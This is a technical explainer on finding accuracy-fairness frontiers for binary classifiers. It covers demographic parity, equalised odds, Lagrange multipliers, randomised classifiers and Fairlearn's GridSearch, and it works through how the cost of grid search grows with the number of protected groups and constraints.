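# Grid search and gradient-based methods for finding accuracy-fairness frontiers, and how their cost grows with the number of protected groups

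## Fair classifiers, the accuracy-fairness frontier and Lagrange multipliers

A binary classifier is a rule that uses recorded facts about a case to choose one of two answers, such as whether to grant a loan. Developers fit the rule to past cases with known outcomes and usually judge it by its error, the share of cases it gets wrong. When the cases are people, the answers may also be distributed unevenly between men and women or between races, and making them more even often raises the error. The accuracy-fairness frontier is the set of best available compromises between low error and even answers. It also matters in law, because a discrimination lawsuit may depend on whether the decision maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality, as Wilms and Heitz point out in *Fairness vs Performance* (2026).

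*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) describes each past case by its features X, such as income and payment history, a protected attribute A, such as race or sex, and a true label Y, which is 1 or 0. Everyone who shares a value of A forms a group. A classifier h uses X to make a prediction h(X), also 1 or 0, and its error is err(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y). The learning algorithm picks h from a family such as linear rules or decision trees. Deleting A from the features does not guarantee fair predictions, because other features can stand in for it, as a postcode can for race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such stand-ins redundant encodings. The definitions that follow therefore constrain the predictions rather than the choice of features.

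### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity is the requirement that every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = a) = P(h(X) = 1) for every group a.

The left side is the group's selection rate and the right side is the overall rate. Their difference, γ_a, is the group's violation. Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, a chapter of the user guide to a Python library of fairness methods, gives an example with ten people in two groups of five. The classifier accepts three people in group a and one in group b. The selection rates are 0.6 and 0.2, the overall rate is 0.4, and the violations are +0.2 and −0.2. A developer who is willing to allow small violations sets a tolerance ε, the largest violation allowed. Since ε limits how far each group's selection rate can be from the overall rate, the rates of two groups can differ by as much as 2ε.

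In Fairlearn's data, the predictions match the true labels exactly, but the classifier still violates demographic parity by 0.2 because group a has more positive labels than group b. Hardt and colleagues identify two serious flaws in demographic parity. It rules out the perfect classifier whenever the label is correlated with the protected attribute, and it allows a lender to select qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the lender selects the same percentage of each group.

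Their alternative, equalised odds, compares only people with the same true label:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = y) for every group a and for y = 0 and y = 1.

A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds. Another of Fairlearn's examples shows how much equalised odds and demographic parity can differ on the same predictions. Seven of ten people have the label 1, and the classifier accepts four of them, three out of four in group a and one out of three in group b. Compared with the overall rate of 0.57, the violations are +0.18 for group a and −0.24 for group b. Of the three people with the label 0, the classifier accepts one, who is in group b, so the violations are −0.33 for group a and +0.17 for group b. The worst violation of equalised odds is therefore 0.33, and it comes from the only person in group a with the label 0. The violation of demographic parity is only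 0.1, because the groups' selection rates are 0.6 and 0.4 and the overall rate is 0.5.

### Two frontiers with one name

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The frontier, often called the Pareto frontier, consists of the classifiers that no other classifier dominates.

If the classifier may label each of the first ten people freely, the perfect labelling has error 0 and violation 0.2. Refusing one of the three accepted people in group a brings the groups' acceptance rates to 0.4 and 0.2, with error 0.1 and violation 0.1. Refusing a second brings both rates to 0.2, with error 0.2 and violation 0. These are the three points of the frontier. Accepting all ten people also achieves parity, but its error is 0.6, so the labelling with error 0.2 dominates it.

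With more groups, the number of measures depends on how the violations are counted. One convention uses two measures: the error and the worst violation over all groups. Agarwal and colleagues plot their experiments this way. Wilms and Heitz also use two measures, but replace accuracy with the decision maker's utility. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses accuracy and the absolute disparity. The other convention treats each group's violation as a separate measure, which gives one measure per constraint, plus one for the error.

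The two conventions can disagree about the same classifier. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. Classifier F has an error of 15% and violations of +0.10, −0.05 and −0.05. Classifier G has an error of 16% and violations of +0.10, −0.10 and 0. F dominates G on error and worst violation, since both have a worst violation of 0.10 and F has the lower error. But F does not dominate G when violations are compared group by group, because G treats the third group at exactly the overall rate and F does not. This disagreement cannot arise with only two groups under demographic parity, since one group's excess determines the other's shortfall. The frontier of error against worst violation is a curve for any number of groups, while the group-by-group frontier gains a dimension with each added group, so a method that is adequate for the curve may be impractical for the surface. Here, "frontier"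 without qualification means the curve.

Papers that work with many measures differ in which ones they use. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) treats the frontier as a set of points in k dimensions, one for each objective, when there are several protected attributes or fairness notions. Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025), in *APFEx*, use one objective for the prediction task and one for each protected attribute. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) keeps each group's accuracy separate. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, use each group's risk, meaning its average loss, instead of fairness violations.

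A developer can sometimes narrow a gap between two groups simply by serving the better-off group worse. If the frontier's measures include the gap, the resulting classifier may be on the frontier because its gap is smaller. If the measures are the groups' risks, the original classifier dominates the new one, which raises one group's risk and lowers no group's. Martinez and colleagues call the exclusion of such classifiers "no unnecessary harm".

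A frontier also depends on which classifiers are considered. Wilms and Heitz consider every possible decision rule, including rules that use the protected attribute, so no technique can beat their frontier. Agarwal and colleagues search only the classifiers that the developer's learning algorithm can produce, and the best of these may fall well short of that frontier.

### The constrained problem and its prices

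To find one point on the curve, fix the tolerance and ask for the lowest error. For demographic parity the problem is:

minimise err(h) subject to γ_a(h) ≤ ε and −γ_a(h) ≤ ε for every group a.

Solving the constrained problem again for a range of tolerances traces the frontier. Optimisation researchers call this the ε-constraint method, and *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (2020) observes that some earlier constrained approaches to fair classification are largely instances of it. The developer has only a sample of cases, so the error and the fairness violations are estimates, and part of the tolerance has to allow for sampling error.

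Demographic parity imposes one equality per group, and equalised odds imposes two, one for each true label. Each equality splits into two inequalities, one against selecting the group too often and one against selecting it too rarely, so m groups give 2m inequalities for demographic parity and 4m for equalised odds. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) gives a formula for any number of labels, which produces the same counts for two labels. Sex and race, each recorded with two values, make four combined groups, so there are 8 and 16 inequalities respectively, and a third two-valued attribute doubles both counts.

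The methods depend on all these constraints being linear in the classifier's rates of positive predictions. Agarwal and colleagues show that many other definitions of fairness can be written in the same form, provided that the set of people used to compute each rate does not depend on the classifier. Calibration does not meet this condition because it measures how often people with a given prediction turn out positive, and changing the classifier changes who gets that prediction.

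Most learning algorithms can minimise an error but have no means of obeying side conditions. The standard remedy moves the conditions into the objective. Number the inequalities by k, write γ_k for the signed violation on the left side of each, and attach to each a Lagrange multiplier λ_k ≥ 0. The Lagrangian is

L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σ_k λ_k (γ_k(h) − ε).

The multiplier λ_k is the weight given to violations of constraint k relative to error. If λ_k is 0.5, one percentage point of violation counts as much as half a percentage point of error. Once the multipliers are fixed, minimising L is an ordinary learning problem on reweighted data, and a standard algorithm can solve it.

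In the ten-person example, let the multiplier λ apply to group a's excess over the overall rate, with all other multipliers set to zero. Refusing one accepted member of group a adds 0.1 to the error and subtracts 0.1 from the violation. When λ is below 1, this raises the Lagrangian, so the perfect labelling still minimizes it. When λ is above 1, refusing members of group a lowers the Lagrangian even after the two groups have reached parity, because a negative violation reduces it further. At λ = 2, the labelling that minimizes the Lagrangian refuses everyone in group a and accepts everyone in group b. The opposite inequality is included to prevent this, and its multiplier penalizes selecting group a too rarely. Only the difference between the two multipliers affects the choice of classifier, so Agarwal and colleagues replace each pair with a single multiplier that may be positive or negative.

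When the multiplier is exactly 1, error plus the multiplier times unfairness is the same for all three frontier points in the example. This follows from a general rule about multipliers. *Optimization with an equality constraint*, an economics tutorial, explains that at the solution, the multiplier equals the rate at which the best attainable value changes as the constraint moves. In fair classification, the multiplier is therefore the amount of error saved per unit of extra tolerance, which is the slope of the frontier. (Where several constraints share one tolerance, the slope is the sum of their multipliers.) Steep stretches of the frontier correspond to high multipliers and flat stretches to low ones, so a search over multipliers searches the frontier by slope, although some frontier points may not minimize the sum for any multiplier.

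### Randomised classifiers

The three frontier points of the example leave gaps: no labelling of ten people has a violation of 0.05. Chance can fill them. A randomised classifier Q is a set of ordinary classifiers with a probability Q(h) for each, and for every prediction it draws one of them and uses its answer. Its error is the weighted average

err(Q) = Σ_h Q(h) err(h),

and the same holds for each selection rate and each signed violation. Now picture every classifier as a point whose coordinates are its error and its signed violations. A coin that picks one classifier with probability q and another with probability 1 − q yields a point on the straight line between them, and varying q covers the whole line. The set of attainable points therefore contains every line between two of its members, which is what it means for a set to be convex. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020)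 uses the same coin to prove that attainable error rates form a convex set.

Mixing classifiers whose fairness violations have opposite signs can cancel those violations, so it can improve the frontier as well as fill its gaps. In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) construct a population with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of equal size. Members of the advantaged group all have the same features, and three quarters of them are qualified. The disadvantaged group splits evenly into two types, one in which half the members are qualified and one in which none are. A deterministic classifier must accept all or none of the advantaged group, so to satisfy demographic parity it must accept everybody or reject everybody, and either choice has an error of 1/2.

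Their randomised solution chooses between two classifiers with equal probability. Both accept the more promising half of the disadvantaged group and reject the rest. One accepts the entire advantaged group, with an error of 1/4 and a violation of +1/4 for that group. The other rejects the entire advantaged group, with an error of 1/2 and a violation of −1/4. The mixture has an error of 3/8 and no violation, though neither classifier satisfies parity alone. For equalised odds, *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) reports a similar gap in a binary classification example, where a deterministic classifier tuned to minimise the violation had a violation of 0.34 and a randomised classifier with about the same accuracy had one of 0.03.

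Wilms and Heitz prove that deterministic cut-offs, one for each group, make up the entire frontier. This appears to contradict Agarwal and Deshpande's result, but the two rest on different assumptions. Wilms and Heitz assume that people's probabilities of success are spread continuously, so a cut-off can select any share of a group, whereas in Agarwal and Deshpande's example it must accept or reject the whole advantaged group. Wilms and Heitz's theorem also covers only fairness scores built from one rate at a time. Equalised odds constrains two rates at once, and Hardt and colleagues show that cut-offs may then fail, because the pairs of rates they can achieve in each group may coincide only when everyone or no one is accepted. Randomisation is thus most useful when cut-offs cannot select every share of a group, the family of classifiers is narrow, or the fairness definition is equalised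 odds.

A randomized classifier is also hard to defend to the person affected. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) objects that the same person may get different answers at different times, and that someone who can keep trying will probably get past even a classifier that is right 99% of the time on each case.

Convexity also helps any search over Lagrange multipliers. Martinez and colleagues prove, for their frontier of group risks, that when the family of classifiers and the risks are both convex, every classifier on the frontier minimises some weighted sum of the risks. Combining several objectives into one number this way is called scalarisation, and a Lagrangian with fixed multipliers is one example.

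### What "gradient-based" means

The term "gradient-based" covers two procedures. One takes gradient steps on the multipliers. The algorithm trains a classifier with the current multipliers, measures its violations, raises the multiplier for each constraint that the classifier breaks, and trains again. The measured violations give the gradient directly, because the slope of L with respect to λ_k is γ_k − ε, the amount by which the violation exceeds the tolerance. The exponentiated gradient method of Agarwal and colleagues works this way, and it can use any learner that accepts weighted examples, including decision trees.

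The other procedure takes gradient steps on the model's own parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, so the error and the violations must vary smoothly with them. A selection rate jumps whenever a prediction flips from 0 to 1, so Mondal and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation based on the hyperbolic tangent. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* follows the gradients of several objectives at once to build a whole frontier. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* builds its frontier during a single training run by saving the current model after each pass through the data, unless a saved model dominates it. A step on the multipliers requires a whole training run, meaning one complete fit of the learning algorithm, while a step on the parameters is a small part of one.

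## How grid search over multipliers works

Grid search fixes a list of multipliers in advance, trains one classifier for each, and then chooses among the classifiers. Each training run solves an ordinary learning problem on reweighted data.

### Turning multipliers into weights

Agarwal and colleagues start from a learning algorithm that accepts two costs for each training example: C⁰ for predicting 0 and C¹ for predicting 1. In ordinary classification, the wrong answer costs 1 and the right answer costs 0. A fairness constraint changes these costs because each positive prediction affects a group's selection rate.

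Take demographic parity with n cases, of which a share p_a belong to group a. One more acceptance in group a raises the group's selection rate by 1/(n·p_a) and the overall rate by 1/n. The group's own constraint contains the first of these rates, and every group's constraint contains the second. Multiplying each effect by its price and collecting the terms that belong to one person gives:

C⁰ = 1 if the true label is 1, and 0 otherwise

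C¹ = δ_a if the true label is 1, and 1 + δ_a otherwise

δ_a = λ_a/p_a − (the sum of all groups' multipliers).

Here λ_a is the single multiplier, positive or negative, for group a's pair of inequalities. The adjustment δ_a is the extra cost of accepting someone from group a, whatever their true label. The tolerance ε adds the same amount to the Lagrangian for every classifier, so it does not appear in the costs or affect which classifier minimizes the Lagrangian. Grid search therefore needs no tolerance during training.

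Most software takes one label and one weight per case, where the weight says how much a mistake on that case counts, so the two costs for each case have to be converted into that form. Only the difference between the costs affects the choice of classifier, so the answer with the lower cost becomes the label and the size of the difference becomes the weight. As long as δ_a lies between −1 and 1, all cases keep their labels, with a weight of 1 − δ_a for positives and 1 + δ_a for negatives. Outside that range, one of these weights would be negative, so the conversion flips the label of the cases it applies to and drops the minus sign. Fairlearn calls this procedure "reweighting and relabelling".

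The adjustments δ, weighted by each group's share of the data, always sum to zero, because a classifier that accepts everybody satisfies demographic parity and should incur no fairness penalty. With two groups, one number therefore determines both adjustments, so the grid is a line, and each further group adds a dimension.

### A worked example

Suppose group a makes up 80% of the data and group b 20%, and an ordinary classifier accepts group a more often. The balance condition is 0.8·δ_a + 0.2·δ_b = 0, so δ_b = −4·δ_a. Adding 0.1 to the cost of accepting someone from group a therefore subtracts 0.4 from the cost for group b. The table gives the resulting weights.

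| δ_a | δ_b | Group a, label 1 | Group a, label 0 | Group b, label 1 | Group b, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 (new label 1) |
| 1.1 | −4.4 | 0.1 (new label 0) | 2.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 (new label 1) |

Suppose ten applicants from group b look identical on paper, and four of them repaid their loans. Without adjustment, rejecting all ten makes four mistakes and accepting them makes six, so the classifier rejects them. With the weights in the second row, rejecting them gives a weighted error of 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 and accepting them gives 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, so the classifier accepts them. In general, it accepts a set of identical applicants if the share who repaid exceeds (1 + δ)/2. This threshold is 30% for group b and 55% for group a, instead of 50% for both.

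A classifier can apply separate bars only if it can tell the groups apart. If the developer has removed the protected attribute from the features, applicants with identical features must get the same decision whichever group they belong to, and the relevant δ is the average over all of them. In a postcode where half the applicants belong to group b, the average of 0.1 and −0.4 is −0.15, and the bar falls to 42.5%. In a postcode with the same 80/20 mix as the whole data set, the average is zero and the bar stays at 50%. The weights can therefore favour a group only through features that correlate with the protected attribute. The attribute is needed only in training, to compute the weights.

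In the third row, the discount for accepting someone from group b exceeds the cost of a mistake. Accepting an applicant who is known to have defaulted now costs 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, less than the zero cost of a correct rejection, so the conversion gives that applicant a positive label with a weight of 0.2. In the last row, the true labels affect only the weights. Everyone in group a has the label 0 and everyone in group b has the label 1, so the algorithm is learning to predict group membership, as it did in the earlier ten-person example at a multiplier of 2.

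Different multipliers can produce the same row. A multiplier of 0.4 on group a's excess over the overall rate gives δ_a = 0.1, and so does a multiplier of −0.1 on group b's excess, because group b's excess is always four times as large as group a's and has the opposite sign. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest searching over δ_a directly and computing the other adjustment from it.

Equalised odds needs a separate adjustment for each true label, and the balance condition holds within each label. With two groups, this leaves two free numbers, one for the positives and one for the negatives, so the grid is two-dimensional. A group's two weights can then move independently, whereas under demographic parity they always add up to 2 until relabelling begins, as 1.4 and 0.6 do.

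One point on the equalised-odds plane reproduces the older reweighting scheme of Kamiran and Calders, which chooses weights that remove the statistical link between the label and the protected attribute. If half of group a and a quarter of group b have positive labels, the scheme gives a weight of 1.8 to group b's positives and 0.73 to its negatives. These weights do not add up to 2, which is why Agarwal and colleagues find the scheme on the grid for equalised odds and not on the grid for demographic parity, the definition it was meant for.

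### The sweep

The reason to expect good classifiers on the grid lies in the make-up of the best randomised classifier. Agarwal and colleagues show that it mixes only classifiers that minimise the Lagrangian at one particular setting of the multipliers. Anyone who knew that setting could obtain one of the ingredients with a single training run. Exponentiated gradient computes it step by step, while grid search tries many settings in the hope that one is close enough. The procedure is:

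1. Choose a set of multipliers, usually spread between a negative and a positive limit.
2. For each one, compute the labels and weights and train a classifier.
3. Measure each classifier's error and violations against the original labels.
4. Discard every classifier that another one dominates.
5. Choose one of the rest, for example the most accurate one whose worst violation is within the tolerance.

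The fourth step usually removes a good part of the grid. With two groups, the sign of the multiplier determines which group it favours, so about half of a symmetric grid favours the group that is already ahead, which tends to increase both the error and the gap. Very large multipliers with the correct sign overshoot parity and create a gap in the other direction. A developer who first trains an ordinary classifier to see which group it favours can skip the wrong half and use the same number of training runs on a finer grid.

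The training runs are independent, so a developer with enough machines can do them all at once, and the sweep takes as long as its slowest run. One sweep yields both the frontier and a single classifier. A developer who later wants a stricter tolerance can return to the fifth step without training new models. Fairlearn requires only that the learning algorithm can fit a model, make predictions and accept a weight for each case.

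The result is an ordinary deterministic classifier, so the same applicant always gets the same answer. Agarwal and colleagues give this as the main reason to use grid search, and they accept that it may reduce accuracy somewhat or leave a modest violation of the fairness constraint. In their experiments with two groups, the loss was small on new data.

Grid search can miss every classifier with a small fairness violation. In the population that Agarwal and Deshpande constructed, the best fair classifier is an equal mixture of two classifiers whose violations are +1/4 and −1/4. Training returns the first when the multiplier on the advantaged group's excess is just below 0.5, and the second when it is just above. Checking the remaining multipliers shows that none yields a violation smaller in magnitude than 1/4. The two deterministic classifiers that satisfy parity in this population never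 minimise the Lagrangian, so a finer grid would not find them.

Evenly spaced multipliers can also produce unevenly spaced points on the frontier. In the earlier ten-person example, a sweep that tries 0.9 and 1.1 would miss two of the three frontier labellings, which minimise the Lagrangian only at a multiplier of exactly 1. Real data sets with thousands of varied cases behave more smoothly, but they can still produce long runs of nearly identical classifiers and sudden jumps. The remedy is to add multipliers on either side of a jump.

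The theory also assumes a learning algorithm that finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Logistic regression minimises a smooth substitute for that error, so the classifier it returns at a given multiplier may not be the one the theory assumes. This is another reason to measure every classifier in the third step rather than infer its fairness from its multiplier.

### Fairlearn's GridSearch

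Fairlearn's implementation, the Python class GridSearch, follows this procedure closely. According to Fairlearn, it generates 10 grid points by default, with multipliers between −2 and 2. Users can change the number of points and the range, shift the grid, or supply their own list of multipliers. GridSearch has handled more than two groups since version 0.4.6, released in May 2020 according to the release list in piwheels' *fairlearn*. The current version is 0.14.0, released in June 2026, and Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* lists no changes to GridSearch. AIF360, another Python library of fairness tools, has a grid search with the same two defaults.

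The range of weights that the limit of 2 covers depends on group size. In the 80/20 example, a multiplier of 2 on group a's violation changes the cost of accepting someone from group b by 2, while the same multiplier on group b's violation changes it by 8. Relabelling in group b begins when the change exceeds 1, so it occurs over half of the first range and seven eighths of the second. With only 10 points, a grid over the small group's multiplier could easily have only one or two where the classifier still learns mostly from the true labels. Developers with a small group should check where the classifiers fall before trusting the default grid.

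GridSearch offers one rule for picking the final classifier. It minimises

(1 − c) × error + c × worst violation,

with c = 0.5 unless the user changes it, so that a percentage point of violation counts as much as a percentage point of error. A classifier with an error of 17% and a worst violation of 0.02 would beat one with an error of 15% and a violation of 0.11, by 0.095 to 0.13. The rule cannot express a requirement such as "the lowest error with a violation of at most 0.05". For that, the developer has to go through the full set of trained classifiers, which GridSearch keeps.

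An earlier version of the source code, Fairlearn's *grid_search.py*, shows some consequences that are easy to overlook:

- The code trains the classifiers one after another, although nothing in the method requires it.
- If the relabelling leaves every case with the same label, it skips the learning algorithm and uses a classifier that always gives that answer.
- It computes the error and the violation for the final choice on the training data, so a flexible model that has memorised the data can look both more accurate and fairer than it is.
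- It never looks up the tolerance. Fairlearn's demographic parity constraint accepts a maximum difference as a setting, but in this version a user who asks for 0.01 gets exactly the same sweep and the same final classifier as a user who asks for 0.1.

Besides demographic parity and equalised odds, Fairlearn's *Mitigations* lists four fairness definitions that GridSearch supports: equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal error rates, and a cap on each group's average loss. GridSearch also works for regression. *Mitigations* also warns that a guarantee of how close to zero an algorithm can bring a fairness measure "does not mean that the results are fair".

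### The census example

Fairlearn's *GridSearch with Census Data* applies the `GridSearch` class to the Adult data set of 48,842 US census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The example treats a high income as a repaid loan and a positive prediction as a loan offer. Sex is the protected attribute. The example removes it from the features, holds back 40% of the records for testing, and trains a logistic regression on the rest.

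Without any fairness constraint, the classifier is right for 85.2% of the 19,537 test records and offers loans to 19.5% of them. Its accuracy is 92.6% for women and 81.5% for men. According to Fairlearn, men receive offers at three times the rate of women. With 6,537 women and 13,000 men in the test set, that means roughly 8% of women and 25% of men receive offers. Removing the sex column did little to prevent this, perhaps partly because the data has a family relationship column with entries such as "Husband" and "Wife".

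The example then runs GridSearch with 31 grid points under demographic parity and keeps all 31 classifiers instead of applying the built-in selection rule. It computes each classifier's error and worst violation on the training data and drops any classifier that another dominates. It then evaluates the remaining classifiers on the test records and plots their accuracy against the difference between the two groups' selection rates.

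The example used a slightly different measure, the worst violation, to discard classifiers, but with two groups it ranks them the same way as that difference does. This is because the worst violation always equals the gap between the two groups' rates multiplied by the larger group's share of the data, which is about two thirds here. With three or more groups the two measures can rank classifiers differently, so a developer who copies the example should use the same measure in both places.

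Along the plotted frontier, the selection-rate gap varies over a much wider range than the accuracy. According to Fairlearn, the sweep can reduce the disparity substantially for a small loss in accuracy. The whole script, including the plots, took 81 seconds, so each of the 31 training runs took less than three seconds on average. With two groups and a simple model, there is therefore little reason to limit the number of grid points.

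The example leaves the final choice to the developer, who would weigh accuracy against disparity within the business's constraints. According to the example, a developer may also prefer to keep the dominated classifiers, because factors other than error and this one disparity may matter. Racial disparity is one such factor. The data include race as well as sex, but the sweep does not penalize racial disparities, so a classifier that narrows the gap between men and women could widen the gap between races while staying on the plotted frontier.

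## Why the grid grows exponentially with groups and constraints

A developer can cover both race and sex by treating each combination of the two as a group. Agarwal and colleagues did this with the census data, recording race as white or non-white, which makes four groups. They ran exponentiated gradient on these groups but not grid search, because the grid would have needed three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, and they considered both "prohibitively costly".

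The objection to grid search is that it takes r^d training runs for r values on each of d axes, so the number of runs grows exponentially with d. This assumes that each free multiplier adds a dimension, that each dimension needs several values, and that the grid has to fill the whole space. The first assumption follows from simple algebra, and the second is hard to avoid. Whether the third holds depends on which frontier the developer wants.

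### Counting the dimensions

Demographic parity with K groups has K multipliers, which affect training only through the K cost adjustments δ_a. Under the balance condition, these adjustments sum to zero when weighted by p_a, each group's share of the data, so any K − 1 of them determine the last one. Setting the multipliers to λ_a = p_a δ_a produces any set of adjustments that satisfies this condition, so the other K − 1 can take any values and the grid has K − 1 dimensions.

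Under equalised odds, the balance holds separately for each true label, so the grid has 2(K − 1) dimensions.

Other constraints follow the same pattern. Fairlearn uses the word "event" for a set of people within which the groups' rates must match. Demographic parity has one event and equalised odds has two. With K groups, each event adds K − 1 dimensions to the grid. If a developer adds a control feature, such as income band, Fairlearn applies the constraint separately within each band. With four groups and five income bands, demographic parity goes from 3 dimensions to 15 and equalised odds from 6 to 30, if every group appears in every band with both labels.

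These counts are much lower than the number of inequalities, and software that doesn't account for the difference can make the search space needlessly large. In Microsoft's .NET version of Fairlearn, the file *Utilities.cs* creates two multipliers for every group, or six for three groups. A full grid over six multipliers with 10 values each would take a million training runs, while a grid over the two free dimensions would take only 100. The .NET version avoids most of the extra runs by drawing its multipliers at random.

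A dimension can also be unnecessary. If two groups have the same distribution of features and the classifier does not see the protected attribute, it selects both groups at the same rate whatever the multipliers are. The developer can then give both groups the same adjustment and search one fewer dimension. In practice few groups are this alike, especially when a developer needs a fairness constraint.

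### The number of values on each axis

The table shows the number of training runs for a grid with 10 values on each axis, and the total time if they run one after another at one second each.

| Groups | Runs, demographic parity | Time | Runs, equalised odds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 seconds | 100 | 1.7 minutes |
| 3 | 100 | 1.7 minutes | 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 4 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1 million | 12 days |
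| 5 | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 100 million | 3.2 years |
| 8 | 10 million | 116 days | 10^14 | 3.2 million years |

With four groups, "prohibitively costly" describes grid search better for equalised odds than for demographic parity. The 1,000 training runs for demographic parity are practical with a fast learning algorithm, though perhaps not if each run takes an hour. Equalised odds needs a million runs, which at about one second each would take 12 days on one machine or 17 minutes on 1,000 machines. A fifth group would multiply that work by 100, so the developer would need 100,000 machines to finish in the same 17 minutes.

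Ten values per axis is modest, since Fairlearn's census example used 31 for its single dimension. At that resolution, four groups would require 29,791 training runs for demographic parity and about 888 million for equalised odds. At one second per run, the equalised odds grid would take 28 years.

It might seem that a grid with many axes could manage with fewer values on each. A worst-case calculation points the other way. Suppose the ideal multipliers lie between grid points, and the developer trains at the nearest grid point instead. For any one classifier, moving from one setting to the other changes the Lagrangian's fairness charge by at most

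(the sum of the differences between the multipliers) × (the classifier's worst violation).

The classifier trained at the grid point can therefore miss the best value at the ideal multipliers by up to twice this amount, calculated with the largest violation any classifier could have. If neighbouring grid values are a distance s apart, the nearest grid point can be s/2 away on every axis, so the differences add up to as much as d·s/2. To keep the same guarantee as d grows, the spacing must shrink in proportion to 1/d. Ten values on one axis then become 64 on each of seven axes, so eight groups under demographic parity need about 4.4 trillion training runs, compared with 10 million at ten values per axis. Real data will rarely be this unfavourable, but the calculation gives no reason to expect a coarser grid to be enough.

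Even a coarse grid with three values per axis (one negative, one zero and one positive) needs 2,187 training runs for eight groups under demographic parity. Under equalised odds it needs 4.8 million, and each additional group multiplies that number by nine.

### Crossing several attributes

The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of protected attributes. With m attributes of two values each, there are 2^m combined groups, and a grid for demographic parity with 10 values per axis requires 10^(2^m − 1) training runs. One attribute requires 10 runs, two require 1,000, three require 10 million and four require 10^15. The number of runs is doubly exponential in the number of attributes because the number of groups, which is already exponential, appears in the exponent.

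If each attribute were constrained separately, three two-valued attributes would add only one dimension each, and the grid would need 1,000 training runs instead of 10 million. But separate constraints can miss serious unfairness. *humancompatible.detect Toolkit for Bias Detection* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that accepts the same proportion of each age group and each race but rejects every young member of one race. Suppose there are two age groups, young and old, and two races, blue and green, and the four combinations are equally common. If the classifier accepts 40% of young green people, 40% of old blue people and nobody else, it accepts 20% of each age group and 20% of each race. It therefore satisfies demographic parity exactly for each attribute, and the unfairness is visible only in groups defined by both age and race.

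### A curve inside a volume

For the frontier of error against worst violation, the grid only has to follow a curve through the space of multipliers, however many dimensions that space has. Each tolerance ε has its own best classifier. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) proves, for multi-class classifiers, that this classifier minimises error plus a penalty for unfairness at one setting of the multipliers. When the tolerance is strict enough to affect which classifier is best, that classifier's unfairness is exactly ε. The ideal multipliers therefore move along a curve as the developer tightens the tolerance.

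The curve covers only a small part of the grid, as an example with three groups of equal size shows. An ordinary classifier accepts applicants who are more than 50% likely to repay. It accepts 50% of group a, 30% of group b and 10% of group c, so the overall rate is 30% and the violations are +0.2, 0 and −0.2. Suppose raising a group's threshold by one percentage point always lowers its selection rate by one percentage point. The most accurate way to meet a tolerance of ε is then to raise group a's threshold by 0.2 − ε, lower group c's by the same amount and leave group b's unchanged.

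An adjustment of δ moves a group's threshold by δ/2, so the ideal adjustments are δ_a = 2(0.2 − ε), δ_b = 0 and δ_c = −δ_a. The grid has δ_a on one axis and δ_b on the other, and the ideal adjustments lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0). If each axis has 11 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, the grid has 121 points. Only three are on this segment, with worst violations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The training runs at the other 118 points add nothing to the frontier.

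Points next to the line can add error without reducing the worst violation. In this example, moving a threshold by x raises that group's error by x². The worst violation is 0.1 at both (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.2), but the overall error rises by 0.67 percentage points at the first and 2 percentage points at the second. The second setting raises group b's threshold unnecessarily and lowers group c's twice as far as needed.

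The share of grid points wasted increases quickly with the number of dimensions. On a grid with 10 values per axis, a path that moves from neighbour to neighbour and never reverses direction along any axis visits at most 28 of the 1,000 points in three dimensions. In seven dimensions, it visits at most 64 of 10 million.

Grid search tests every point on the grid because the developer does not know in advance where the curve lies. Other methods can find the curve with less computation. For any one classifier, the Lagrangian is a linear function of the multipliers. The lowest value that any classifier can achieve is therefore a concave function of the multipliers, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, which is where the ideal multipliers lie. A search can climb towards that point from any start, using the violations measured after each training run as the slope.

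*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) gives an algorithm that computes the ideal multipliers for any set of fairness bounds in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. Agarwal and colleagues trace the frontier by running exponentiated gradient once at each of several tolerances between 0.001 and 0.1. Their limit on training runs per tolerance grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so the exponential cost of tracing this frontier comes from the grid, not the problem itself.

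### When the developer wants the whole surface

The setting (0.2, 0.2) is no longer wasted when the frontier treats each group's violation separately. It leaves group c exactly at the overall rate, and any classifier in the example that does so with a lower error allows another group a larger violation. A developer who wants to see every such compromise needs results from all over the plane.

Every method needs a minimum number of classifiers to cover the attainable violations. Suppose each group's violation can range from −0.2 to +0.2, and the developer wants a classifier within 0.05 of any attainable combination. Each classifier covers a range 0.1 wide for each group, so covering the full range takes at least four classifiers per free violation. If every combination of the K − 1 free violations is attainable, the developer needs at least 4^(K−1) classifiers, which is 64 for four groups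 and 16,384 for eight. Under equalised odds, eight groups need at least 268 million. Exponentiated gradient could find each classifier efficiently, but it would still have to find all of them.

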